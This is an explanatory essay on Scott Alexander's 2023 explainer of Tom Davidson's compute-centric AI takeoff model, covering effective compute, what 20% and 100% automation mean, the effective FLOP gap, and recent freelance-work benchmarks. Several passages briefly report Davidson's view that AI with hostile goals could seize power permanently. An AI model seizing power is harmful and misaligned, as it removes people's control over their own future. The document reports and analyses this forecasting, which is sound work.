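# Astral Codex Ten's 2023 explainer of Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff speeds

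## The blog post, the report and the ideas they rest on

"Davidson On Takeoff Speeds" is an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten on 20 June 2023. It explains a technical report by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, on AI takeoff, the transition from AI systems with a modest effect on the economy to systems that could do all of the economy's mental work. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) treats the computing power used to train AI as the main driver of that transition. Davidson's median estimate is that it will take about three years to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

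Alexander writes for a general audience. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists posts on crime rates, European politics and a book review contest as well as recurring posts on AI, so a post there about an economic growth model can reach people who weren't looking for one. In February 2022 he explained Bio Anchors, the earlier Open Philanthropy forecast that Davidson built on, and in February 2026 he assessed how accurate it had been.

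Open Philanthropy belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money and careers where they do the most good. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander put the foundation's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. Open Philanthropy therefore had a practical reason to want good forecasts. The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

Davidson circulated a draft of the report in January 2023 and was still presenting it as a draft in March, when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, hosted his talk, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The page on the funder's site is dated 27 June 2023, a week after Alexander's post. Alexander counts from January, and he warns in his footnotes that the numbers were out of date. OpenAI had since released its language model GPT-4,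 which by some estimates was trained with about ten times as much computation as the largest systems of January. He kept the older figure for consistency.

### Counting computation

Training an AI system means repeatedly adjusting an enormous number of internal settings, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. That arithmetic is measured in FLOPs, which are single operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a figure of about 10²³ FLOPs (a one followed by 23 zeros) for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. With numbers this large, people in the field talk in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and four OOMs are a factor of ten thousand.

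Raw FLOP make a poor yardstick over time, because researchers keep finding training methods that get the same performance from less arithmetic. Davidson counts effective compute instead: physical computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, with the algorithms of 2020 set at one. If a FLOP spent with 2025 methods does what ten FLOP did with 2020 methods, software has the value ten. For the largest training run at any time he writes:

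*effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent*

Researchers raise the software term, chip makers raise FLOP per dollar, and investors decide how much to spend. Suppose a laboratory spent $10 million on its largest training run in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and ten times as much in 2025. Suppose also that FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years, the trend Bio Anchors extrapolates, and that the software term reached ten, Davidson's illustrative value for 2025.

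| | 2020 | Five years later | Growth | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 10 million | 100 million | ×10 | 1.0 |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | ×4 | 0.6 |
| Software | 1 | 10 | ×10 | 1.0 |
| Effective compute | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ | ×400 | 2.6 |

The growth factors multiply, so the OOMs add. The laboratory performs 40 times as much arithmetic as before, but its effective compute has grown 400-fold, or about half an OOM a year.

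This scale rests on a strong assumption. Davidson supposes that some amount of computation, however vast, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had had two to five years to experiment with it. He then treats every later improvement in method as reducing the amount needed. The scale cannot represent an invention that achieves something no amount of 2020-style training could, or a shortage of training data, which Davidson leaves out of the model.

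### Bio Anchors and what Davidson added

Davidson took his approach from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated when someone could afford to train an AI about as capable as a person. Cotra began with several guesses at how much computation this would need, most of them with some tie to biology. They ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, if training resembles what a brain computes while a child grows up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it has to match everything that nervous systems computed over the course of evolution. She weighted these guesses, assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and projected falling chip prices and rising budgets to estimate when enough computation would become affordable. According to Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, she gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost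 80% by 2100.

In that calculation, chips and algorithms improve at a steady rate, regardless of what AI can do by then. Davidson made two large changes, which he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post that announced his draft. First, he used standard models from growth economics to tie the rate of improvement to research spending, so progress speeds up as spending rises. Second, he let AI systems do part of the work, so a system that handles a tenth of the tasks in chip design and AI research hastens the arrival of one that handles a fifth, and so on. Alexander introduces this idea with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. He suggests that perhaps Codex does 1% of the work of making a new AI, and some later system will do 5% or 50%.

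Alexander gives this loop slightly too much credit for Davidson's earlier AGI date. Davidson's median date for AGI, meaning AI that could perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, is 2043. He reports that Bio Anchors gives 2053 with the same guesses about training requirements. Alexander's explainer attributes the earlier date to the "intelligence explosion", and in 2026 he again described Davidson's contribution as a term for self-improvement. Davidson lists two further causes. His model allows larger maximum training budgets, and it includes the possibility that enormous computing power for running AI systems, as opposed to training them, could bring full automation sooner.

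Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the number of OOMs of effective compute between AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform 100%, and his best guess is four. The speed is the number of OOMs by which the largest training run grows each year. At the laboratory above's rate of half an OOM a year, four OOMs would take nearly eight years. Davidson's median is three years, mostly because AI systems increase the speed as they take over more of the research, and partly because his simulations also sample shorter distances.

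### Three questions from sixty-six parameters

The explainer does not use that division. Alexander opens with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski, and presents the post as penance for having called this kind of takeoff "slow". After a recap of Bio Anchors, he picks the three questions that most interest him: how much more computation full automation needs than 20% automation, how AI will feed back into AI progress, and what might slow that feedback. He answers them in turn, gives the forecast, and tests how easily it changes. Then he discusses the rival view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, that progress may come in a sudden jump.

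By Alexander's count, the model has sixteen main parameters and fifty "additional" ones, so he had to leave most of it out. His question about training computation covers the distance, and his questions about feedback and bottlenecks cover the speed. He discusses investors' money under feedback, but has no heading for how much progress a dollar of ordinary human research buys. Davidson fitted those returns to historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research goes with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research goes with about one and a quarter doublings of software quality. He lists these returns among the parameters with important roles in the simulation.

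For readers who want more, Alexander recommends the playground, an interactive version of the model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, coded the simulation, which Davidson calls the Full Takeoff Model, and built a website around it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the site, where visitors can enter their own parameter values and watch the graphs and tables change. The site also has a summary of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, a second summary with more aggressive assumptions about training requirements, an analysis of which parameters matter most, a comparison of scenarios, and a full mathematical description.

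Alexander links to the analysis of parameters but says he prefers the playground. The playground is a good way to see what happens when one number changes, but readers need the 10,000 runs, which Epoch singles out as "specially important", to see how wide the range of outcomes becomes when every number is uncertain at once.

Davidson's summary page for the report, at Open Philanthropy, suggests what to read based on the reader's background. Non-technical readers should watch a video presentation, read a blog post and then use the playground. Moderately technical readers should read a short summary, use the playground and then read a long summary. He points readers with a background in growth economics to a concise mathematical description. He advises everyone against reading the full report from top to bottom.

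So much material was already available that another neutral summary would have added little, but an outside writer could add judgement. Holden Karnofsky had already written a "layperson-compatible summary" of Bio Anchors on the blog Cold Takes, but he helped to run the foundation that had commissioned the forecast. Alexander was free to ask, and does ask, whether forecasters adjust their parameters until the answer matches the prevailing mood. He also admits where he could not follow the mathematics, which gives newcomers a sense of how hard the material is. And he places the report in the debate it was meant to inform, so that readers who have never heard of either camp can see why anyone would build such a model.

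A short account has to leave things out. A fair way to judge the post is by what someone who reads nothing else learns about each part of the model: what the quantity is, what value Davidson gave it, how unsure he was, and how much the answer depends on it.

Alexander explains effective compute reasonably well by that test. He defines it in a parenthesis as compute adjusted for progress in algorithms, and he makes clear that the model ranks all AI systems by it. He does not mention that the adjustment is relative to 2020 algorithms. The 10³⁵ FLOP he quotes for human-level AI therefore looks like the amount of physical computation required, although better algorithms would reduce that amount. He gives the uncertainty in the 10³⁵ estimate, about ten orders of magnitude, in a footnote.

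Alexander's 2023 post covers the software term poorly. It gives two rates, both in quoted passages, of a doubling about every two years and a doubling roughly every year. It omits the rate the model starts from, which is a doubling every two and a half years. It also leaves out that Davidson called the uncertainty in the historical data massive and warned that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and speed up takeoff.

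Alexander's 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections. Effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Software accounted for most of the difference, improving about threefold a year instead of by 30%. After five years of threefold growth, one FLOP is worth about 240 FLOP with the original methods, compared with ten in Davidson's illustration. The threefold figure is uncertain, since measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Davidson had flagged software progress as a parameter to watch, but readers who had only the explainer could not have known this.

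## What "from 20 percent to 100 percent" measures

Davidson's three years run from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Most of the terms in this definition have technical meanings, and Alexander replaced several with everyday words. These changes matter most to anyone trying to tell whether the three years have begun.

Other writers measure takeoff from a later point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson explains in a footnote on the Open Philanthropy page that he chose an earlier period, from AI that already has huge effects but falls short of people to AI that matches them, because he thinks it matters more.

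### Tasks weighted by pay

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that the brain does or that a person could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much of the work in manual jobs. He divides work as finely as possible, so proofreading a document counts as a set of smaller tasks. At the smallest scale, AI either can or can't do a task, so nobody has to decide how much to count partial success.

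Each task then gets a weight. The formula appears in the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, in a section that Davidson advises most readers to skip:

*weight of a task = money people earn while doing it ÷ all the money people earn*

Suppose an economy has two workers. A solicitor earns $60 an hour and spends ten hours a week drafting letters and thirty advising clients. A receptionist earns $15 an hour and spends forty hours a week on scheduling. Together they earn $3,000 a week. Drafting and scheduling each account for $600 of that, so each has a weight of 20%, and AI that could do only one of them would score the same on Davidson's measure whichever it was. But AI that could do the scheduling would threaten the receptionist's whole job, while AI that could draft the letters would take over a quarter of the solicitor's week and might leave both people employed.

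The weights are based on pay in 2020 and do not change. A task keeps its weight even if AI later makes it nearly free, and tasks invented after 2020 have no weight. Davidson lists the changing set of tasks as one weakness of his measure.

An AI can "readily" do a task only if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority.

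To "automate" a task, AI must also be able to do it in the quantity people do. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only once there is enough computing power to run copies that write more than a billion equally good ones. A system that can do half of all tasks could automate almost nothing if the available hardware can run only one copy. Davidson's definition of AGI requires only one copy. In his simulations, the quantity condition usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year, because whoever can train such a system usually has plenty of computing power to run it.

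The measure leaves out the cost of using AI to do the work. Davidson defends this by noting that an advanced chip rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second, while a standard estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵. By this estimate, ten chips could perform as many operations as a brain for about $10 an hour, and prices were falling. He concedes that the first AI able to do a valuable task might still be very expensive to run.

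At 100%, AI systems could collectively replace all human mental work. Davidson thinks his model better fits many narrow systems working together than one general system. He also believes that by this point AI could very likely take power from humanity permanently.

### Why 20%, and what it is worth

Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One or two lucky applications, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough for AI to reach 5%. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so starting there would leave out much of the change.

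He also gives the 20% a value in money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers as pay, so a fifth of that pay is $10 trillion. This is what AI could add each year if organisations used it wherever they could do so readily and at a profit. The figure is a little high because many tasks include some physical labour, but it also leaves out that AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced, because it is cheaper to run, and that it would speed up investment and technical progress.

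By the same arithmetic, 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of these tasks. Alexander objects in a footnote that AI companies may capture only a fraction of the value they create, especially when they give their products away. Davidson had allowed for this, and the value created would have to be five times even the highest market estimate to reach 1%.

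### "Jobs" and "theoretically smart enough"

In Alexander's version of the forecast, AI will take about three years to go from doing 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing 100%. He defines "can automate" as "theoretically smart enough to automate", and adds that real automation depends on companies tuning the AI for specific tasks and supplying the machinery. His two changes of wording shift the 20% starting point in opposite directions.

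Counting whole jobs instead of tasks puts the 20% threshold later, because AI can reach 20% of tasks by doing parts of many jobs, like the solicitor's letters, before it can do any job from start to finish. Davidson quotes a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks machine learning could automate, but few are fully automatable. Both counts reach 100% at the same time, since AI that can do every cognitive task can do the mental part of every job. Counting jobs therefore gives a shorter takeoff for the same technology.

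Alexander's definition drops "readily," which places the 20 percent milestone earlier. AI that is capable of doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work may still be years from a form that firms could profitably fit into their routines. If AI needs almost as much ability to take over part of a job as to take over all of it, useful partial automation will arrive only shortly before full automation. Davidson counts this as a reason to think that the effective FLOP gap, the difference in training computation between his two milestones, is small. This reasoning isn't apparent from Alexander's definition alone.

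Davidson counts the plumber's work of looking and listening for the fault, choosing a repair and deciding on each action second by second, but not the physical labour. Alexander correctly points out that, however intelligent the AI, it can't do plumbing until somebody gives it a robot body. But this suggests that plumbing as a whole is among the jobs AI "can" do, with only the robot missing. Because Davidson's total excludes physical labour, AI could reach 100% while every plumber still had work. An AI that guided an untrained person through a repair over a headset would have done all the plumbing he counts.

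Alexander could have kept Davidson's terms in a short post, since Davidson's own brief announcement, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses both "readily" and "cognitive tasks". Leaving the number of copies out of the definition matters less, because Alexander later explains how a company that has trained a capable AI could run 100 million copies.

The looser wording also affects Alexander's remark that the three-year figure would be less worrying if he were sure AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs. His doubt is reasonable under his own definition, because nobody in June 2023 could say how many jobs GPT-4 was theoretically smart enough to do. But it is hard to defend under Davidson's, because reaching 20% would mean that organisations could have added about $10 trillion a year to world output by spending a year fitting the AI of 2023 into their work. Davidson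 writes in the full text that AI was "not close" to 20%. He wrote that before GPT-4, but GPT-4 alone would have had to raise the share more than twentyfold to get there.

### What AI can do and what happens to the economy

The 20% and 100% milestones both concern what AI could do. Davidson calls the time between such points "capabilities takeoff". He distinguishes it from "impact takeoff", the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to AI transforming it. He measures impact mainly through economic growth, for instance by how many years it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. The recent rate is about 3%.

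AI's impact can lag behind its capabilities. If regulators, safety concerns and equipment shortages keep advanced AI out of most industries, and those obstacles give way over decades, a fast capabilities takeoff would produce a slow impact takeoff. The reverse could happen if organisations adopt advanced systems faster than they adopted weak ones. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI from having almost any economic effect until an AI with goals hostile to ours seizes power.

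Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important question, but he trusts his forecasts of it less because they depend on extra assumptions about regulation, equipment and the labour of putting AI to use. He expects it to be slower than capabilities takeoff, unless most of the impact comes suddenly after AI has passed human ability. In the typical run of his simulation, world output doubles every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. He warns that these growth rates are very probably too high because the model has no delay between developing an AI and deploying it.

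The results can't be read as a forecast of unemployment because, in the simulation, people whose tasks are taken over by AI move at once to tasks that AI can't yet do. Davidson lists this as a limitation.

A reader of the explainer could easily miss this. Alexander does distinguish, in a parenthesis, between being able to automate a job and automating it. But he later writes that AI will go "from 20% of the economy to 100%" in about three years, which sounds like a statement about output. He goes further in his conclusion, writing that someone will create an AI that can perform an appreciable fraction of human tasks, that millions of copies will be available almost immediately, and that "a substantial fraction of the workforce will be fired". Within months, or years at most, he writes, AIs will be running every part of the economy.

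Davidson didn't forecast those layoffs. Alexander doesn't directly say he did, but he later jokes that Davidson and Open Philanthropy will be able to say they drew a curve roughly like this process, so readers will naturally take the scene as what the forecast means. The only delays Alexander allows for, in footnotes, are a deliberate slowdown and a laboratory that holds back its AI. He doesn't mention ordinary delays, such as a hospital taking three years to change its record system.

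This mistake encourages people to watch for the wrong warning. In Alexander's scene, mass firings come before AI that is smarter than its users. Davidson thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI being able to kill everyone will be many years shorter than his model predicts. It could plausibly be negative, meaning dangerous systems might exist before the $10 trillion shows up in the statistics. Takeoff could therefore be over before the layoffs that people expect to mark its start.

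### How much paid work AI can do

Since 2025, researchers have built several tests from paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the total as 240 projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects where the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

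The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's model Fable 5, while The Decoder reported 16.1%. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the 16.1% covered 218 of the 240 projects and would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. The Center probably finished the evaluation afterwards, because 15.8% matches 38 successes in all 240 projects.

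Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham's comparison for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). By July 2026 the Center was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise each draft. Even so, the Center judged that a client would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 deliverables it chose to display. One, a ring design, looked good from a distance but had crude prongs.

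*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of occupations. The OpenAI team asked professionals averaging 14 years' experience, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, to write tasks typical of their work. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%.

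Newer models have done better on a variant called GDPval-AA. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA. Such ratings rank models against one another. In the version Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares the models' outputs with no human work as a standard. The ratings therefore can't be converted into a share of work done.

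Two other tests use harder professional tasks. The recruitment company Mercor built APEX-Agents from tasks in three highly paid professions and mixed the relevant documents in with unrelated files. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers longer professional workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it, a few points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Success | Best score |
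|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | People judge the result at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI judge finds that the answer meets a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
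| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public tasks in 55 sub-industries | – | The outcome passes verification | 45.9% (2026) |

These percentages depend on which tasks the researchers picked, so although three are above 20% and the fourth is close, they are not directly comparable with Davidson's 20%. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a judge can see or hear, which favours design and video. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, however much that occupation earns, and it leaves out occupations with little digital work, so it does not count the thinking that plumbers do. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, with a median length of 4.0 hours against 2.34 in GDPval, and states that the new set is not weighted by GDP.

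The units also differ, since Davidson counts the smallest pieces of work while the Remote Labor Index scores whole projects. An agent that does nine-tenths of an animation well and spoils the rest gets zero, so the index could understate AI's share of tasks. GDPval probably overstates it, because the agent receives one clear instruction and all the files it needs, and doesn't have to find out what a client wants or respond to complaints. Brand and Burnham conclude that even if scores were very high, people would keep their jobs but delegate and check more.

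No test measures whether adopting the AI would be profitable, which is half of what "readily" means, but the Remote Labor Index allows a rough calculation. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. If Fable 5 spent all of that on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with the average of $600 that clients paid, and someone would still have to pick out the acceptable results. A firm could do much better by using AI only for the kinds of project it handles well.

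Checking the work is difficult to automate. The Center tuned an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the accompanying 3D model was malformed, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the file.

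Davidson acknowledges in the full text that his capability measures are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today", and that they risk being inventions of a growth model. His forecast therefore has no observable starting date. If AI crossed 20% in late 2025, his median of three years puts full automation in late 2028. If AI hasn't crossed 20% yet, the same median puts it in late 2029 or later. The scores so far are compatible with both.

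## How much more computing full automation needs

Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap between his 20% and 100% milestones is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from about one to eight plausible. At a steady half an order of magnitude a year, crossing the gap would take two years at the low end of that range and sixteen at the high end. The full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, ranks the gap second only to the training requirement for AGI among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

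Davidson could not measure the gap because nobody had trained the system at either end of it. He collected indirect evidence and weighted each piece from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Sets an upper bound | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Lowers that bound to about 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences in training cost between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
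| Improvement with scale within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | About 2–3 OOMs | 3 |
| Practical difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

His shorter summary merges the two rows on brains and puts them at about two OOMs.

### The upper bound and the 7.5 OOM error

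The computing gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI must be smaller than the gap between existing AI and AGI, since existing AI could not do 20% of tasks. Davidson's median guess is that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run he knew of, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratio is 3.3 × 10¹¹, or about 11.5 orders of magnitude, which he rounds up to 12 as the upper limit on the gap.

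He then lowered his estimate of the gap to at most nine OOMs. After trying GPT-2 and GPT-3 and looking at papers on how performance improves with scale, he judged that even 300 times PaLM's computation, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not be enough for AI to do 20% of tasks. Market data suggested an even narrower gap. The value AI added seemed to double about every two years, and training runs grew by about one OOM in the same time. If the AI of 2022 could already do 1% of tasks, a generous assumption, reaching 20% would take a little over four doublings, and so more than four OOMs. That puts the starting point above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

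On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander starts with 10²⁴ FLOP for current AI and 10³⁵ for human-level AI. He concludes that the gap between 20% and full automation must be less than 12 orders of magnitude, then subtracts three because current AI seems far from 20%, which leaves nine. But the figures he starts with are only 11 orders of magnitude apart, which would leave eight. His 12 and nine come from Davidson's figure of 10³⁶ FLOP for human-level AI.

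The two requirements differ because they are for different kinds of AI. The 10³⁵ figure is Bio Anchors' median for "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. Davidson adds an OOM because he thinks AGI is harder. Alexander uses the older figure for the requirement but the newer bounds for the gap, so a reader who checks his subtraction will get a different answer. The discrepancy is a factor of ten, which is small compared with the ten OOMs of uncertainty he mentions. He also writes that Davidson subtracts the three OOMs "artificially", without mentioning that the subtraction is based on a judgement about scaling and on market data.

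In a footnote, Alexander notes that the report gives the first bound as 7.5 OOMs, "which I think is just an error". He is right. Davidson's summary page gives the inputs as 10³⁶ and 3 × 10²⁴, which are about 11.5 OOMs apart, but puts the gap below 7.5. The next item on the page lists nine OOMs as a tighter bound, although nine is higher than 7.5. The page is dated a week after Alexander's post and still has the wrong number.

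Several other quantities in Davidson's work come to 7.5 OOMs. One is the distance from PaLM to 10³² FLOP, his best guess for the training compute needed to automate 20% of tasks. Another is the distance from the market-based starting point of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to AGI. He may have copied one of these into the wrong line, but the error doesn't affect his best guess of four OOMs.

### Evidence from AI systems

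GPT-3 took about 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson assumes that better algorithms contributed another factor of three, for a total of about 2.5 orders of magnitude. His "extremely rough sense" is that an AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do them all, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. He lowers this to four because newer training methods get more improvement from the same computation, then raises it back to about five because the economy contains more than language tasks.

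The board game Go gives a smaller estimate that is more firmly tied to human ability. The world's best player is rated about 2,800 Elo points above an intermediate amateur. DeepMind's Go program gained roughly 300 to 700 points each time its training computation doubled, so covering that range would take four to nine doublings, or one to three OOMs. Getting to the top from just below professional level, where people begin to earn money from the game, would take only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. But this is one game, and an AI that improves quickly at Go may still be unable to do most jobs.

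To estimate how much tasks vary in difficulty, Davidson uses researcher Lukas Finnveden's projections of how larger GPT models would score on language tests. In one projection, the models need about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing to pass 90% on the last test than on the first, and in another they need about five. Davidson lowers the figure to three, partly because newer methods should narrow the range and partly because one of the tests closely resembles what the models do in training. He then adds two because researchers choose tests that are suitably hard for current models, and the tasks in the economy weren't chosen that way.

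The training method also affects how much computing a model needs. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, has 139 million parameters (adjustable settings), and GPT-1 has 117 million. But AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10¹⁹, a difference of more than four OOMs. AlphaStar learned by trial and error, which gives noisier feedback than predicting text. If some jobs require that kind of training and others don't, Davidson would expect a gap of more than four OOMs.

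Alexander writes that the step from automating 20% of jobs to automating 100% may be bigger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the gap is probably more than the two OOMs between those models. Readers may have used GPT-4, but the comparison replaces an estimate of about five OOMs with a minimum of two. The two OOMs also fit only the higher estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 10²⁵ FLOP. With the older estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Alexander kept, GPT-4 would be about one OOM above GPT-3.

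### Evidence from brains

Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume and intelligence that a brain 10% bigger might add about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times as big takes 24 successive increases of 10%, so he extrapolates to a gain of about 110 points. That is the difference between an IQ of 45 and an IQ of 155, which seems enough to go from doing under 20% of tasks to doing nearly all of them.

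He converts this into training computation with the "Chinchilla" rule, under which a model with ten times as many parameters should also get ten times as much data. Training such a model takes 100 times as much computation, so the gap is two OOMs. But people with bigger brains don't get ten times as much experience to learn from. If AI resembles people in this respect, ten times the computation would be enough, so the gap would be one OOM. Measuring from an IQ of 70 to 125 halves the gap again.

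Comparisons between species are looser. The difference between chimpanzee and human brains suggests one to two orders of magnitude more computing. The difference between rat and human brains suggests four to six, if rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of human mental work. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

All these comparisons put intelligence on a single scale, but AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. Davidson gives the example of calculators, which can multiply seven-digit numbers even though someone with an IQ of 45 can't do so in their head. His announcement, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, adds that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without bringing anyone close to automating the rest. If AI reaches 20%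 automation by similar shortcuts, it could stay there for a long time.

Alexander makes better use of this evidence by suggesting that people of low intelligence can do 20% of jobs, and that their brains differ from those of very intelligent people by less than one order of magnitude. He then raises the same objection as Davidson, that AI already writes coherent, well-spelled essays that many people of low intelligence couldn't.

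### Partial automation and long tasks

Two further considerations pull in opposite directions, and Alexander's explainer mentions neither.

One factor is how hard it is to automate only part of a job. Davidson imagines an economy with 100 basic tasks, in which every larger piece of work, such as giving a presentation, uses 90 of them. AI learns the basic tasks one at a time in random order. Because handing work back and forth between people and AI is troublesome, employers can't use AI for a presentation until it can do 80 of the 90 tasks. On average, AI reaches that point after learning about 89 of the 100. Automation then goes from almost nothing to complete soon afterward.

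Firms normally get around this by reorganising the work, which can take decades. Davidson's definition of "readily" allows them only one year, which strengthens the effect. He gives the effect a weight of 4 but doesn't estimate its size.

The other consideration is horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors that means roughly how much an AI has to process before anyone can tell whether a change to its settings made it better. This is very little for predicting the next word, but it might be months of work for running a research project, and training would need many such examples. If training on tasks with a ten-second horizon is enough to automate the first 20%, and automating the rest needs a horizon of a month, the training compute differs by more than five OOMs. Davidson gives this a weight of only 2, because the concept is debatable and he doesn't know whether the two levels of automation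 would need very different horizons.

Davidson arrived at four orders of magnitude (OOMs) partly by averaging the weighted evidence. If AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, he lowers the guess to two or three, since there is less room between existing AI and AGI. If it needs 10³⁸ or more, he raises the guess to five or six, because such a high requirement probably means that some tasks need long horizons. Because his guess varies with the AGI requirement, the median gap in his random simulations is 3.3 OOMs rather than four.

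The comparisons with brains, which treat ability as one scale, give small gaps, while the comparisons between AI tasks, which allow for uneven ability, give gaps of around five OOMs. A reader who expects AI to remain much better at some kinds of work than others therefore has a reason to choose a number above four. Alexander calls the considerations "hand-wavy", which is fair to the numbers but obscures this useful disagreement. Davidson himself uses the phrase "extrapolating heroically" about his IQ calculation. Alexander's range of one to nine OOMs, "densest around 4", doesn't help that reader choose. Its upper end is also Davidson's outer limit, one OOM above the range Davidson calls plausible.

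### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

In Davidson's model, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, provided that the training requirement for AGI stays the same. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of four orders of magnitude puts 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, and a gap of six puts it at 10³⁰, so AI starts to help with research after a much smaller training run.

In a simplified calculation, the largest training run starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year while people do all the research. Once AI can do 20% of tasks, growth rises to one OOM a year. This is 2.5 times as fast, about the speed-up Davidson gets from automation during takeoff.

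| | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | 20 | 15 |
| Years from 20% to 100% | 4 | 6 |
| Years until AGI | 24 | 21 |

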